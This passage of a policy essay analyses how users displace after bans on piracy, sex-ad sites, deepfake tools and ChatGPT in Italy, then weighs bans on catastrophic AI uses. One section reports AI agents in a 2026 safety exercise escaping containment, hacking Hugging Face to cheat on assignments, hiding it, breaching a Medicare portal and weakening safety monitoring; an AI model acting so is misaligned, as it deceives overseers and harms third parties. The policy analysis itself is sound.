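The researchers worked within a university programme that receives unrestricted funding from the American film industry's trade association, though they say nobody else controlled the study. Three months is also too short to show whether people eventually found new piracy sites. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* reports that later research has again found that blocking increases legal viewing. It also reports that blocking has mixed effects on the use of unblocked piracy sites and that nobody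 has established how long the gains last.

### The closure of American sex advertising sites

In 2018 the two largest American websites for sex advertising stopped running the ads within two weeks of each other. On 21 March Congress passed a package of bills, including FOSTA, that made websites liable for knowingly assisting sex trafficking. Craigslist removed its personal ads two days later. On 6 April the Justice Department seized Backpage, whose founders faced money laundering charges. FOSTA became law only on 11 April, so the government closed the largest site without it.

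*Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns* (Zeng, Smith and Danaher, 2022) measured displacement by comparing 153 American cities, some of which had relied on the two sites much more than others. If the closures caused advertisers to move, rival sites should have grown most in the cities that had relied on the two sites most, and they did. Over the period after the closures, an average of about 0.4 advertisements appeared on other sites for each one that disappeared. By the seventh month the figure was 0.73 and still rising, so a study that stopped after a few weeks would have found much less displacement.

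More than three-quarters of the increase went to sites based outside the United States, beyond the reach of the new law. Two of the remaining sites changed their registration from American to foreign addresses that year. Customers could easily find the surviving sites, nearly all of which appeared in the first 20 Google results for phrases such as "Backpage alternative site".

Zeng and colleagues detected neither the fall in trafficking that the law's supporters had hoped for nor the return of women to the streets and increase in violence that its opponents had warned of. They estimated that trafficking cases fell by 2.5%, prostitution arrests rose by 5.7%, killings of women fell by 1.6% and rapes rose by 2%, but none of these changes was statistically distinguishable from zero.

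They attribute this to the movement of advertisements, which is a plausible explanation but not the only one. Recorded cases don't capture all trafficking, arrests depend on how hard the police are looking, and the figures for killings and rapes cover the whole population, not just people who sell sex. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the advertising moved than that the closures did not affect anyone's safety.

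### Predicting displacement from an AI ban

These cases suggest that displacement is likely to be low when most users are casual and don't know where else to go. It is also likely to be lower when a ban reaches many suppliers at once, because someone who loses one site but already uses three others loses little. A lawful alternative can draw people away, as paid streaming did for some film pirates. It also helps if suppliers need a presence in the country or authorities can block those abroad, which is why Zeng and colleagues suggest having internet providers block some illegal services.

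Displacement also depends on whether a measure removes the thing people want or only a convenient route to it. Closing Megaupload, which stored pirated files itself, increased sales of major films, according to two studies that Danaher and colleagues review. Closing Kino.to, a German site that mostly linked to files stored elsewhere, did not increase legal viewing, and new linking sites replaced it. A nudification website is more like Kino.to, because the image model behind it remains available to new sites after it closes.

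The comparison with ordinary crime is weakest on distance. A thief who moves to another district has to travel there and learn its streets, but someone looking for another nudification tool needs only a search engine. AI tools may also be easier to replace than sex advertising sites, because an image generator is useful even if no one else uses it, while an advertiser needs a site that customers already visit.

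Piracy also differs from fake nudes in that a film pirate can pay to watch the same film legally. There is no lawful way to get a fake nude of an unwilling stranger, so people who wanted one must either give up or break the law again. A ban on AI therapy is likely to have a high displacement rate, even among casual users, because a general chatbot is a legal and familiar substitute.

Counting users can also be misleading when the harm falls on other people. Suppose 100 people each make one fake nude a month on a website. After a ban, 90 stop and the other ten install a model at home, where each makes ten images a month. The number of users has fallen by 90%, but the number of images is the same. Private software gets easier to use over time, so a displacement rate measured one year may be too low for the next.

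Regulators need to measure displacement differently when a ban applies to police or employers. Switching is slower for an organisation than for a person with a browser, because an organisation usually has to choose a supplier, pay for a product and train its staff. But police can avoid these steps by asking another force to use the banned tool for them, as they did in San Francisco and Austin, so a regulator would need logs of such requests from before and after the ban.

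## What moved after AI tools were banned

Evidence on displacement is thinner for AI bans than for piracy and sex advertising. The three best-documented cases are a four-week block on ChatGPT in Italy, a company's ban on AI models of real people, and a US law against publishing sexual deepfakes, which coincided with the closure of a large deepfake site. In all three, people lost a tool or site they had been using, but none directly tests a ban on an AI application. Italy's is the only case in which a government cut off an AI tool, and ChatGPT had many lawful uses.

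### Sexual deepfakes after the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a US federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 28 April 2025, and President Trump signed it on 19 May.

Between those dates, on 5 May, MrDeepfakes shut down. It was one of the largest sites for sharing sexual deepfakes, and its operators blamed a "critical service provider" that had permanently ended its service. Nobody has confirmed that the vote led the provider to leave. MrDeepfakes had itself launched in 2018, a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum.

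*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) examined what happened next on three surviving sites. One was 4chan, where users of the "Adult Requests" board ask others to make fake nudes. To avoid sending visitors to the other two, the researchers call them Website A, a forum with a section for AI fakes, and Website B, an image-sharing site where users choose the labels for their own uploads.

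Comparing activity before and after the vote would not be enough, because these sites grow and shrink for many reasons. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro therefore used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of unaffected groups that stands in for what would have happened without the intervention. For the fakes section of Website A, they built the mix from the site's other sections, such as those for TikTok clips and ordinary celebrity photographs. They chose the weights so that the mix followed the fakes section as closely as possible from November 2024 until the vote. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. The estimated effect in any later week is

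effect = Y − (w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₙXₙ)

where Y is the number of posts in the fakes section, each X is the number in another section, and each w is that section's weight. Suppose the best mix was 70% TikTok clips and 30% celebrity photographs. If those sections had 1,000 and 1,500 posts in some week after the vote, the mix predicts 0.7 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 1,500 = 1,150 posts in the fakes section. If the fakes section actually had 1,900, the estimated effect is 750 extra posts.

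To check whether a gap like that could have arisen by chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for the other sections, treating each in turn as if it were the affected one. The fakes section departed from its mix more sharply than any of the 26 sections suitable for comparison did from theirs. Without a real effect, that would happen about once in 27 times, a p-value of 0.037.

| Site and category | What they counted | Average weekly gap | p-value |
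|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes | Posts | +737 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, "Adult Requests" | Posts | +3,294 | 0.100 |

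The gaps on Website A and 4chan are large compared with the usual number of posts. Over the whole study, Website A's fakes section had about 1,500 posts a week and 4chan's request board had about 10,000. The result for 4chan is statistically weaker because only nine other boards were suitable for comparison, so the p-value could not have been lower than 0.1.

Some of the counts measure abuse better than others. Website B's "AI-generated" label also covers pictures of invented people, and some users may have switched to it from "Fakes" or "Celebrities". The counts for those two labels did not change significantly.

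The researchers read 1,000 opening posts on 4chan and found that 86% asked for a sexual fake, but a request doesn't always produce an image. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) found that only 62 of 17,702 requests for images on another 4chan board received one in reply. More requests could even mean that people were having trouble finding fakes elsewhere.

### Did the vote and the closure cause the rise?

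Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro write that the Act's passage caused the increases on Website B and 4chan. The timing makes this hard to establish, because their design treats the vote and the closure of MrDeepfakes as one event and can't show which of them mattered.

Website A's rise began in mid-March, about six weeks before the vote. When the researchers moved the start date back to 16 March, the estimated gap barely changed, at 763 posts a week, but the mix matched the earlier period far better, which suggests the break came in March. Users may have anticipated the law, but 16 March was also a UK deadline for websites to assess the risk of illegal content. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro say they cannot separate the two explanations.

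An incident took all of 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April, and the site came back three days before the vote. The request board then recovered faster than the other boards, which might be because of the vote, the closure or a backlog of requests.

The comparison groups are also all other kinds of pornography, so they can't show how fast AI fakes would have grown anyway. AI tools were improving quickly at the time. In February 2025, for example, the Chinese company Alibaba released Wan, an open-weight video model. A year later, Wan accounted for two-thirds of the fake sexual videos that *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) collected from 4chan's request board. A new tool like this would have increased activity in the AI sections but not the others, just as displacement would.

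The results also don't give a displacement rate, which would require knowing how much activity stopped at MrDeepfakes. The study includes only lifetime totals for that site, 48,734 posts from 1,880 contributors, which average about 134 posts a week over seven years. Website A alone gained five and a half times that many, so using the average as the loss would give a displacement rate of 550%.

The number of contributors is just as hard to explain by movement alone. An extra 111 contributors a week for 23 weeks comes to about 2,560, more than had ever contributed to MrDeepfakes. Some may have been counted twice, because anyone who returned after two months was counted as newly active, and people who had only watched videos on MrDeepfakes may have started posting elsewhere. Even so, much of the growth probably came from people with no connection to the closed site.

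The choice of targets supports the same conclusion. MrDeepfakes allowed only fakes of celebrities, and Website A has a similar rule, so it is a natural place for MrDeepfakes users to go. 4chan has no such rule. Most of the requests that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read there seemed to concern private individuals, often described as wives, coworkers or classmates, and MrDeepfakes would not have allowed fakes of them.

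The study is more convincing as evidence that the threat of prosecution did not reduce activity on these sites. It does not test the whole Act, because the data end in September 2025 and the platforms' duty to remove images began on 19 May 2026, a year after the signing. The Act also punishes people who publish images, not those who make or supply the tools, so it did not target nudification websites or image models.

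The law changed some people's methods. Medeiros and colleagues analysed 282,154 comments on 4chan from June to November 2025 and found regular users moving to private groups on Session, an encrypted messaging app. One said that sharing there "isn't technically covered in the law". Another said that a popular creator distributed his models only through torrents "because he is American". None of this movement would appear in a count of public posts.

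### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai, an American website for sharing AI image models, had 12 to 13 million visitors a month by November 2024 (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026, *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*). Most of its models are small add-on files that teach a general image model to draw a specific subject, such as a celebrity's face. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that someone with a powerful home computer could make such a file in about 15 minutes from as few as 20 photographs. It counted almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since November 2022.

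In April 2025 Civitai stopped users from making money from content that depicted real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. A month later, in *Policy Update* (2025), it banned all such content, however innocent, and said that payment companies had required the change. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai also cited new AI rules in the United States and Europe. The TAKE IT DOWN Act may have indirectly helped to remove some tools, although it does not cover them.

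Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their files. Volunteers on the chat service Discord had already begun to copy the models to Hugging Face, a much larger site that hosts AI models of every kind. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that the volunteers wrote software to upload models in batches. The copies appeared under names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so a search for a celebrity would not find them. A separate website let users look up a deleted Civitai model and follow a link to the copy.

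The journalist who found the copies used a list of deleted models from Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich. Their study of Civitai, *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), covered more than 230,000 models. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, so the 5,000 copies were roughly a tenth of those deleted. The share that survived is probably higher, because the count included only copies that were on one host and listed on the volunteers' website.

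It also counts models, not how much people used them. If volunteers saved the most popular models first, a tenth of the files could account for far more than a tenth of the downloads. Deleting a model from Civitai also didn't remove the copies already on people's computers.

Hugging Face's rules prohibit sexual content made without explicit consent, but the company was slow to act. It did not answer 404 Media's questions, and the models were still available more than a week later. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the company removed some of the models after Transformer sent it their addresses, but left others online and did not ban the most active uploaders. One model Transformer found had been on the site for almost five months, so it predated Civitai's ban and was not displaced by it.

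Tensor.Art, another model-sharing site, attracted many of Civitai's creators. But in July 2025 it too came under pressure from payment companies and restricted pornography and depictions of celebrities. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* concluded that creators were running out of easy places to host their models.

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, studied the wider market a year later by searching eight model-sharing sites for image models advertised for uses that such sites prohibit or restrict. They found 23,947, counting copies separately. Their data show a mass transfer of models to CivArchive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai first tightened its rules. CivArchive stores descriptions of models with links to files on other sites and publishes no content rules.

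About 12% of the models in the study remained available through CivArchive after the original host banned them. The study could not count banned models that had disappeared completely, so this figure is not a survival rate.

Of the models, 935 depicted real people, compared with almost 35,000 that Hawkins and colleagues had found before the ban. But the two studies used different methods, and a keyword search misses models with disguised names. Wang and colleagues found 621 harmful models of any kind on Hugging Face, where 404 Media had traced more than 5,000 models of real people. So far fewer models disappeared than the drop from 35,000 to 935 suggests. The drop is better evidence that a newcomer searching for a celebrity's name would now find far fewer models.

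How much this matters depends on whether users will put up with the inconvenience. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, argue that making abuse harder reduces it even when determined people can get around the obstacles. Their best evidence is Stable Diffusion 2, an open-weight image model whose developer had removed sexual pictures from its training data. Users could have trained it to produce nudes, but on Civitai the researchers found only 186 sexual models built on it, compared with 37,075 built on the previous version.

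This shows that people avoid an inconvenient tool, but it doesn't show that they give up. The previous version was still available, and many probably kept using it. Similarly, Medeiros and colleagues saw mentions of models and other tools on 4chan rise briefly in July and August 2025, and suggest that Civitai's ban may have pushed users there. Their data begin in June, after the ban, so they can't compare this rise with the level before it.

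Technical progress may also reduce the ban's value. Newer tools can make a sexual image or video of a person from one photograph, so users no longer need a special model of that person's face. This matters most for people who are not famous, since hardly anyone would have shared a model of them. In early 2026, 56% of the fake sexual images and videos that Cui and colleagues found on 4chan's request board depicted non-celebrities.

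### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying that its maker, OpenAI, had no legal basis for collecting people's data to train it. The authority lifted the block at the end of the month after OpenAI responded to its concerns. The block gave researchers an unusually clean natural experiment, because Italy lost the tool almost overnight while its neighbours kept it.

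Economists used the block to study programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code where much of the activity is public. They compared the change in Italy with the change in similar countries over the same days, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if Italian output fell by 5% while output elsewhere rose by 1%, the estimated effect would be about −6%.

David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky published a first analysis within weeks of the ban and replaced it a year later with a larger one. The table compares both with a longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025).

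| Analysis | GitHub users | Period after the block | Main results in Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* | Over 8,000 in Italy, Austria and France | Two working days, then three more | Software releases fell by about half for two days among users who listed an organisation, then recovered |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* | Over 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | Four working days | No significant change in overall output; users closed about a third fewer issues, meaning reported bugs and tasks |
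| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 in Italy, France and Portugal | The four weeks of the block and four weeks after it | Output fell by 6.4%, and use of new programming languages by 8.4% |

The striking fall in releases deserves little weight because only about 2% of users released any software on a typical day, and broader measures of output did not change significantly. The claim does not appear in the later analysis.

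The 2024 analysis and the longer study disagree about inexperienced programmers. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that users with newer accounts became about 8% more likely to produce something on a given day, and that project owners accepted more of their work. They suggest that faulty code from ChatGPT had been misleading these users. In an earlier test they cite, 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions contained errors. Bonabi and colleagues, however, found that inexperienced programmers lost the most output.

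Both studies could be right if the early gain soon reversed, and Kreitmeir and Raschky saw it shrink within days. But the four days they studied came just before Easter, while Bonabi and colleagues followed programmers throughout the block. The longer study is therefore the better guide to the effects of a lasting ban, though neither covers private code, which includes most of the code companies write.

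Many Italians tried to get around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) estimated the change in Google searches for VPNs, using synthetic controls made from other EU countries. On the first working day, searches rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale of relative interest, and the increase faded over the next three days. Searches are evidence only of interest, but the decline would make sense if people found a VPN and stopped looking.

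The researchers also checked Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. Use of its ordinary entry points barely changed, but use of "bridges", unlisted entry points that are harder for a website to detect, rose by about 9%.

Output changed more than would be expected from a block that was so easy to get around. One explanation is that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on their computers and networks, so a programmer who could use ChatGPT at home might lose it at work. Finding and setting up a workaround also takes time. Other AI coding tools, such as GitHub Copilot, remained available, but Copilot then only completed code, while ChatGPT could also explain an error or discuss a design.

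Nobody measured how many Italians used ChatGPT before and during the block, so this case doesn't give a displacement rate either. The drop in output suggests only that workarounds and substitutes did not fully make up for the lost access.

### Bans and removals in 2026

The newer measures against nudification tools should eventually provide better evidence, since they target the application itself. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have measured where users went after any of these measures took effect, and the EU ban has been in force for only a few days.

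By June 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could no longer find nudification apps in the app stores. But its traffic figures for nudification websites end in March, so they cannot show whether people who lost an app went to a website instead. The figures could serve as a baseline if someone counted visits to the same sites again, along with any new ones.

Creating fake intimate images became an offence in the UK on 6 February 2026, while Cui and colleagues were collecting posts from 4chan. They found 24,105 fake sexual images and videos in 41 days, but 4chan's users are anonymous, so the data can't show whether British users stopped. Wang and colleagues' data end on 31 May, a month before supplying a nudification tool became a crime in the UK.

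Hugging Face remains a possible destination. In July 2026, Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reported that AI Forensics, a European non-profit, had found tools on the site that could generate sexual deepfakes. The group tested popular ones that run on the site itself, which require neither a powerful computer nor the skill to install a model.

### Who moved and what stayed stopped

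| Case | Who or what moved | How quickly | What stayed stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN vote and closure of MrDeepfakes | Some 4chan regulars went to private groups; an unknown number of MrDeepfakes users went to other sites | Activity elsewhere rose within weeks, or even before the vote | MrDeepfakes itself, with no sign of a fall on the other sites |
| Civitai's ban | Model files, copied by a small group of volunteers | One day to CivArchive, about two months for 5,000 copies on Hugging Face | Easy searching by name, and perhaps most of the deleted models |
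| Italy's block | An unknown number of ChatGPT users, through VPNs and Tor | From the first working day | Some use at work, until the block ended |

In every case, committed or well-organised people moved within days. Civitai's users, unlike burglars, could rely on a few volunteers to move the tools for everyone. Anyone who wanted a deleted model only had to find the new link. A regulator who counts the people who move will therefore underestimate how much of the activity can resume.

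The bans had a lasting effect mostly on casual and convenient use. A person browsing Civitai can no longer come across a model of an actress, and an Italian employee could not open ChatGPT on a company network that blocked VPNs. These effects depended on intermediaries and employers as well as on the bans. Civitai's ban would probably have achieved more if Hugging Face had compared new uploads with a list of the deleted files. Renaming a file doesn't change its digital fingerprint, and the journalist at 404 Media used these fingerprints to help find the copies.

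Advance notice helped the volunteers too, who used the roughly one month between Civitai's first restrictions and its full ban to organise. Governments usually have to give more notice. The EU published its nudification ban more than four months before it took effect, which gave honest companies time to comply but also let people who wanted to keep using the tools download them first.

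## What application bans can do about the gravest AI risks

A fake nude or a wrongful arrest harms one person at a time. Some researchers and politicians worry more that AI could help kill enormous numbers of people, or that people could lose control of AI and be unable to correct or shut down systems acting against their interests. The survey by Schwab and colleagues showed that legislators wrote few existing bans with these dangers in mind.

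### Arguments for and against

Supporters of application bans can point out that a ban keeps AI away from decisions in which one mistake would be catastrophic, even if nobody understands why the AI makes mistakes. A language model that invents a legal precedent wastes a judge's time, but the same fault in a system able to launch missiles could start a war.

A ban can also make a dangerous product less profitable. If no army could lawfully buy a drone that picks out people and kills them, fewer companies would develop one. This argument is weaker for general-purpose models, whose developers earn money from programming, office work and conversation. The abilities that make a model useful for those tasks are largely the ones that cause concern. For example, a model that can find software flaws to repair can also find flaws to exploit.

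Finally, a ban may make stricter limits easier to adopt. The EU lengthened its list of banned practices less than two years after the first eight took effect, and officials who learn to test image generators could later test other systems. But an early ban may not lead to further limits. States banned blinding lasers in 1995 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, and three decades later the treaty has no rule on autonomous weapons.

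Critics reply that banning a use leaves the model's abilities intact, so a thief, a careless employee or a foreign army can still use them for the banned purpose. Investment also moves to permitted uses that build the same abilities. A company barred from making autonomous weapons could still develop drones, perhaps for mountain rescue, that navigate without a signal and recognise people from the air. An army could later combine those abilities in a weapon.

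Critics also object that harm can occur before any product reaches the public. If half the danger arises inside laboratories, even a perfectly enforced ban on public deployment leaves at least half of it in place.

### Harm during testing and limited use

An incident in 2026 gave critics evidence for that last objection. During a safety exercise, more than a thousand OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped their contained computing environment and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing company, to find answers to their assignment. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions.

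Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. In one, an agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the breach happened in June and the Australian government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable. Later in October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

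These incidents show a limit of application bans, although none came close to a catastrophe and a safety exercise is where a developer should want to discover such behaviour. A rule against selling AI for cyberattacks would not have covered the hacking of Hugging Face, because OpenAI was not offering a product for that purpose. The attack was an unintended result of a permitted activity. Rules on how securely a company contains its tests would have been more relevant.

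Some catastrophic uses of AI are easier to prohibit than others. The table applies three questions from the earlier checklist to four such uses, and the answers are judgments.

| Application | Can drafters define it? | Can outsiders see it? | What could replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of nuclear launch | Yes for the launch decision, less clearly for the advice behind it | Hardly at all | Human decision-makers, with little loss |
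| Autonomous weapons | Partly: weapons that target people are a clearer category than autonomy in general | Poorly: the difference may be in the software | Remotely piloted weapons, at some military cost |
| Design of biological agents | Yes for the purpose, poorly for the tools | Only when someone orders materials or begins laboratory work | Other AI tools, or human expertise |
| Automated AI research | Poorly: assistance shades into automation | Poorly from outside, better from inside the company | Human researchers, at the cost of speed |

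### Control of nuclear launch

Countries would give up very little by banning AI from launching nuclear weapons. The main military reason for automating a launch is to guarantee retaliation if an enemy's first strike kills the country's leaders. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter for this purpose in the 1980s, although its designers reportedly left the last step to officers in a bunker. Nuclear-armed submarines are a safer way to preserve the ability to retaliate, because they would probably survive a first strike and have people on board.

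Several governments have promised to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In its 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review*, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. Britain and France joined it in a similar statement that year. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea joined neither statement.

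These are political commitments with no inspections and no penalty for breaking them, and a later government can abandon them. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, but the United States and Russia voted against it. A country may therefore be willing to declare its own policy but not to accept an international process that could examine it.

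The promises also differ in scope. The Lima statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, so a country could comply with it while AI analysed radar signals, judged whether an attack was under way and recommended a response. The 2022 statements also cover actions critical to "informing" the decision.

An incident in 1983 shows why the wider wording matters. A Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, correctly judged this to be a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles. A person with only a few minutes and a confident recommendation from an AI system may find it harder to disagree. A ban on automated launch would leave that person formally in control even if they always followed the software's recommendation.

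Other countries could not verify from outside a ban on delegating nuclear launch decisions to AI, because satellites cannot see the software in a command bunker. The ban may hold anyway, because a country that delegates this decision endangers itself too and gains little. Here a use ban deals with most of the specific danger, provided it also covers AI advice to the people who decide. It does not reduce the risk that people will start a nuclear war themselves.

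### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross warns in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that armed forces are already using them and that they are spreading fast. This makes them harder to ban than weapons nobody has yet.

The definition covers machines that few people want to prohibit, such as a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles. The UN and the Red Cross therefore propose to prohibit only weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and weapons that deliberately target people, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

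Weapons designed to recognise and attack people are easier to define than unpredictable weapons, because a lawyer can ask what the designers intended. Predictability is a matter of degree, and an army could claim that its own tests had shown a weapon to be predictable enough. A ban on weapons designed to attack people would still leave a gap, since a weapon that aims at vehicles will kill the people inside.

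Outsiders would struggle to check compliance with either rule. A drone that a soldier flies by radio can look identical to one that chooses its own target, and a software update can turn one into the other. Investigators might learn which kind it was only by recovering a drone after an attack. Armies could use remotely piloted drones instead, but an enemy can jam their radio links, which gives armies a strong reason to prefer drones that can finish an attack without a pilot.

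EU law does not help here because the AI Act excludes military systems. The main international talks have taken place under the CCW, where a group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons for about a decade. The group adopted its latest report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. It was preparing for a review conference in Geneva that November, which the UN and the Red Cross had called the "clearest path available" to binding rules (ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*).

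The conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Magnus Løvold (2026), a supporter of binding rules, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, its main provisions were in square brackets, which mark text that diplomats have not agreed on. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included the prohibitions.

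The experts have 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and only then will governments decide whether it should be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing laws of war already cover these weapons. The CCW's 128 member states decide by consensus, so either country can block a binding text in 2028.

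The experts now have a mandate to draft a text, so the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference was partly right to call the result a significant step forward. But the mandate does not settle the content or legal force of a ban, which are its two most important features.

Supporters could instead negotiate elsewhere, as states did for the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, counts 98 states that support or are open to negotiating binding rules. A treaty among these states could deter their companies from making the weapons and make it more embarrassing for other countries to use them. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine or cluster munition treaties and would probably stay out of this one.

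Even a successful treaty would reduce only part of the risk. It could prevent swarms of cheap drones from hunting people by age or clothing, which is a plausible route to mass killing. But it would not stop armies from using AI to choose targets for human pilots, or restrain a hostile AI system that had escaped control.

### Design of biological agents

Developing a biological weapon is already illegal under the Biological Weapons Convention and many national laws, whatever tools the offender uses. A ban on using AI for this purpose would therefore add little. It might allow a heavier sentence, but that is unlikely to deter someone planning a pandemic.

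A ban on the tools would matter more, but it is much harder to write. Biological design tools are AI models trained on data such as protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. Scientists use them to look for new drugs, vaccines and enzymes. A model that can design a protein to attach to a human cell may help someone develop a treatment or something harmful, and no one can tell which from its code. General-purpose chatbots are another route to harm, because they can explain published science to untrained people.

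Some developers limit the training data instead. The Arc Institute and its partners left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the data for Evo 2, a large DNA model they released in 2025. This limits the model's capabilities, which makes misuse harder for everyone but also makes the model less useful to researchers who study those viruses. Someone with suitable data and expertise could still try to restore the missing capability.

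Regulators could adapt the safeguards test in the EU's nudification ban to systems that foreseeably give dangerous biological help. That would cover general chatbots without banning all use of AI in biology. But open-weight models would be as hard to control as they are when used to make fake nudes, and it would be even harder to judge whether safeguards are "adequate", because even a few failures could be too many.

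A would-be attacker can easily replace a banned AI tool with another. To make something, though, they need equipment, skill and usually DNA from a supplier, who may stop them by screening orders. AI can weaken this safeguard too. In 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned versions of hazardous proteins could get past the software that suppliers used for screening. The team worked with suppliers on an update that caught most of them. Improving screening is likely to do more good than adding another offence, because screening applies to every buyer, including an attacker whom nobody has identified.

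### Automated AI research

AI research is the least conspicuous of the four applications, and some people consider it the most dangerous. They worry about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better system, which then builds an even better one. If each round is faster than the last, people may not have time to find out whether the newest system is safe. A fault in one generation, such as a tendency to deceive its supervisors, could also pass to the next.

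This is no longer a remote prospect. Anthropic has warned that AI will soon be able to improve itself without human involvement, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to use of AI in research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

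A company can automate AI research without any customers, by using an unreleased model on its own computers to write code, run experiments and propose the design of the model's successor. A ban on selling automated research would therefore miss most of the activity, so a useful ban has to cover internal deployment.

The forbidden act is also hard to define. Hardly anyone objects to a program that completes a line of code for an engineer. At the other extreme, an AI system might choose the research questions, run the experiments and train its successor with almost no human involvement. Between these extremes, AI can take over the work in small steps, which leaves no obvious place to draw the line.

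A formula from computer science helps to show where a line might matter most. Gene Amdahl devised the argument behind it in the 1960s to show how much a computer gains when only part of a task runs faster. Suppose that AI takes over a share p of research and does that part s times as fast as people. If the steps have to follow one another, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

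Most of the acceleration in research comes from removing the last human steps. If AI works 100 times as fast as people and takes over 80% of the work, research becomes only 4.8 times as fast, because people still do the other 20% at their usual speed. At 95% it becomes about 17 times as fast, and at 100% it becomes 100 times as fast.

A rule could therefore allow extensive AI assistance and still limit the pace of research. If people had to keep doing a fifth of the original work at their usual speed, research could never become more than five times as fast, however good the AI became. A regulator might reserve some steps for people, such as deciding whether to start a large training run and reviewing the safety tests of the resulting model.

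The calculation is simplified. A shortage of computing power would also slow research, and a clever system might need fewer of the reserved steps. People under pressure to keep up could approve the AI's proposals without reading them, which would technically comply with the rule but remove the delay it was meant to create.

Inside the company, however, the activity leaves evidence. Computers record which program changed code and who approved an experiment, and engineers know how much of their work they have handed over to AI. Inspectors could examine that evidence, and California's SB 53 is a small step in this direction. The law does not forbid any internal use, but it requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for internal use, and it protects certain employees who report dangers.

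Human researchers are the obvious substitute for automated ones, but a company that uses only human researchers falls behind competitors that automate. A ban is therefore most likely to shift automated research from laboratories that comply to rivals that don't, possibly in another country.

### The proposed US bans

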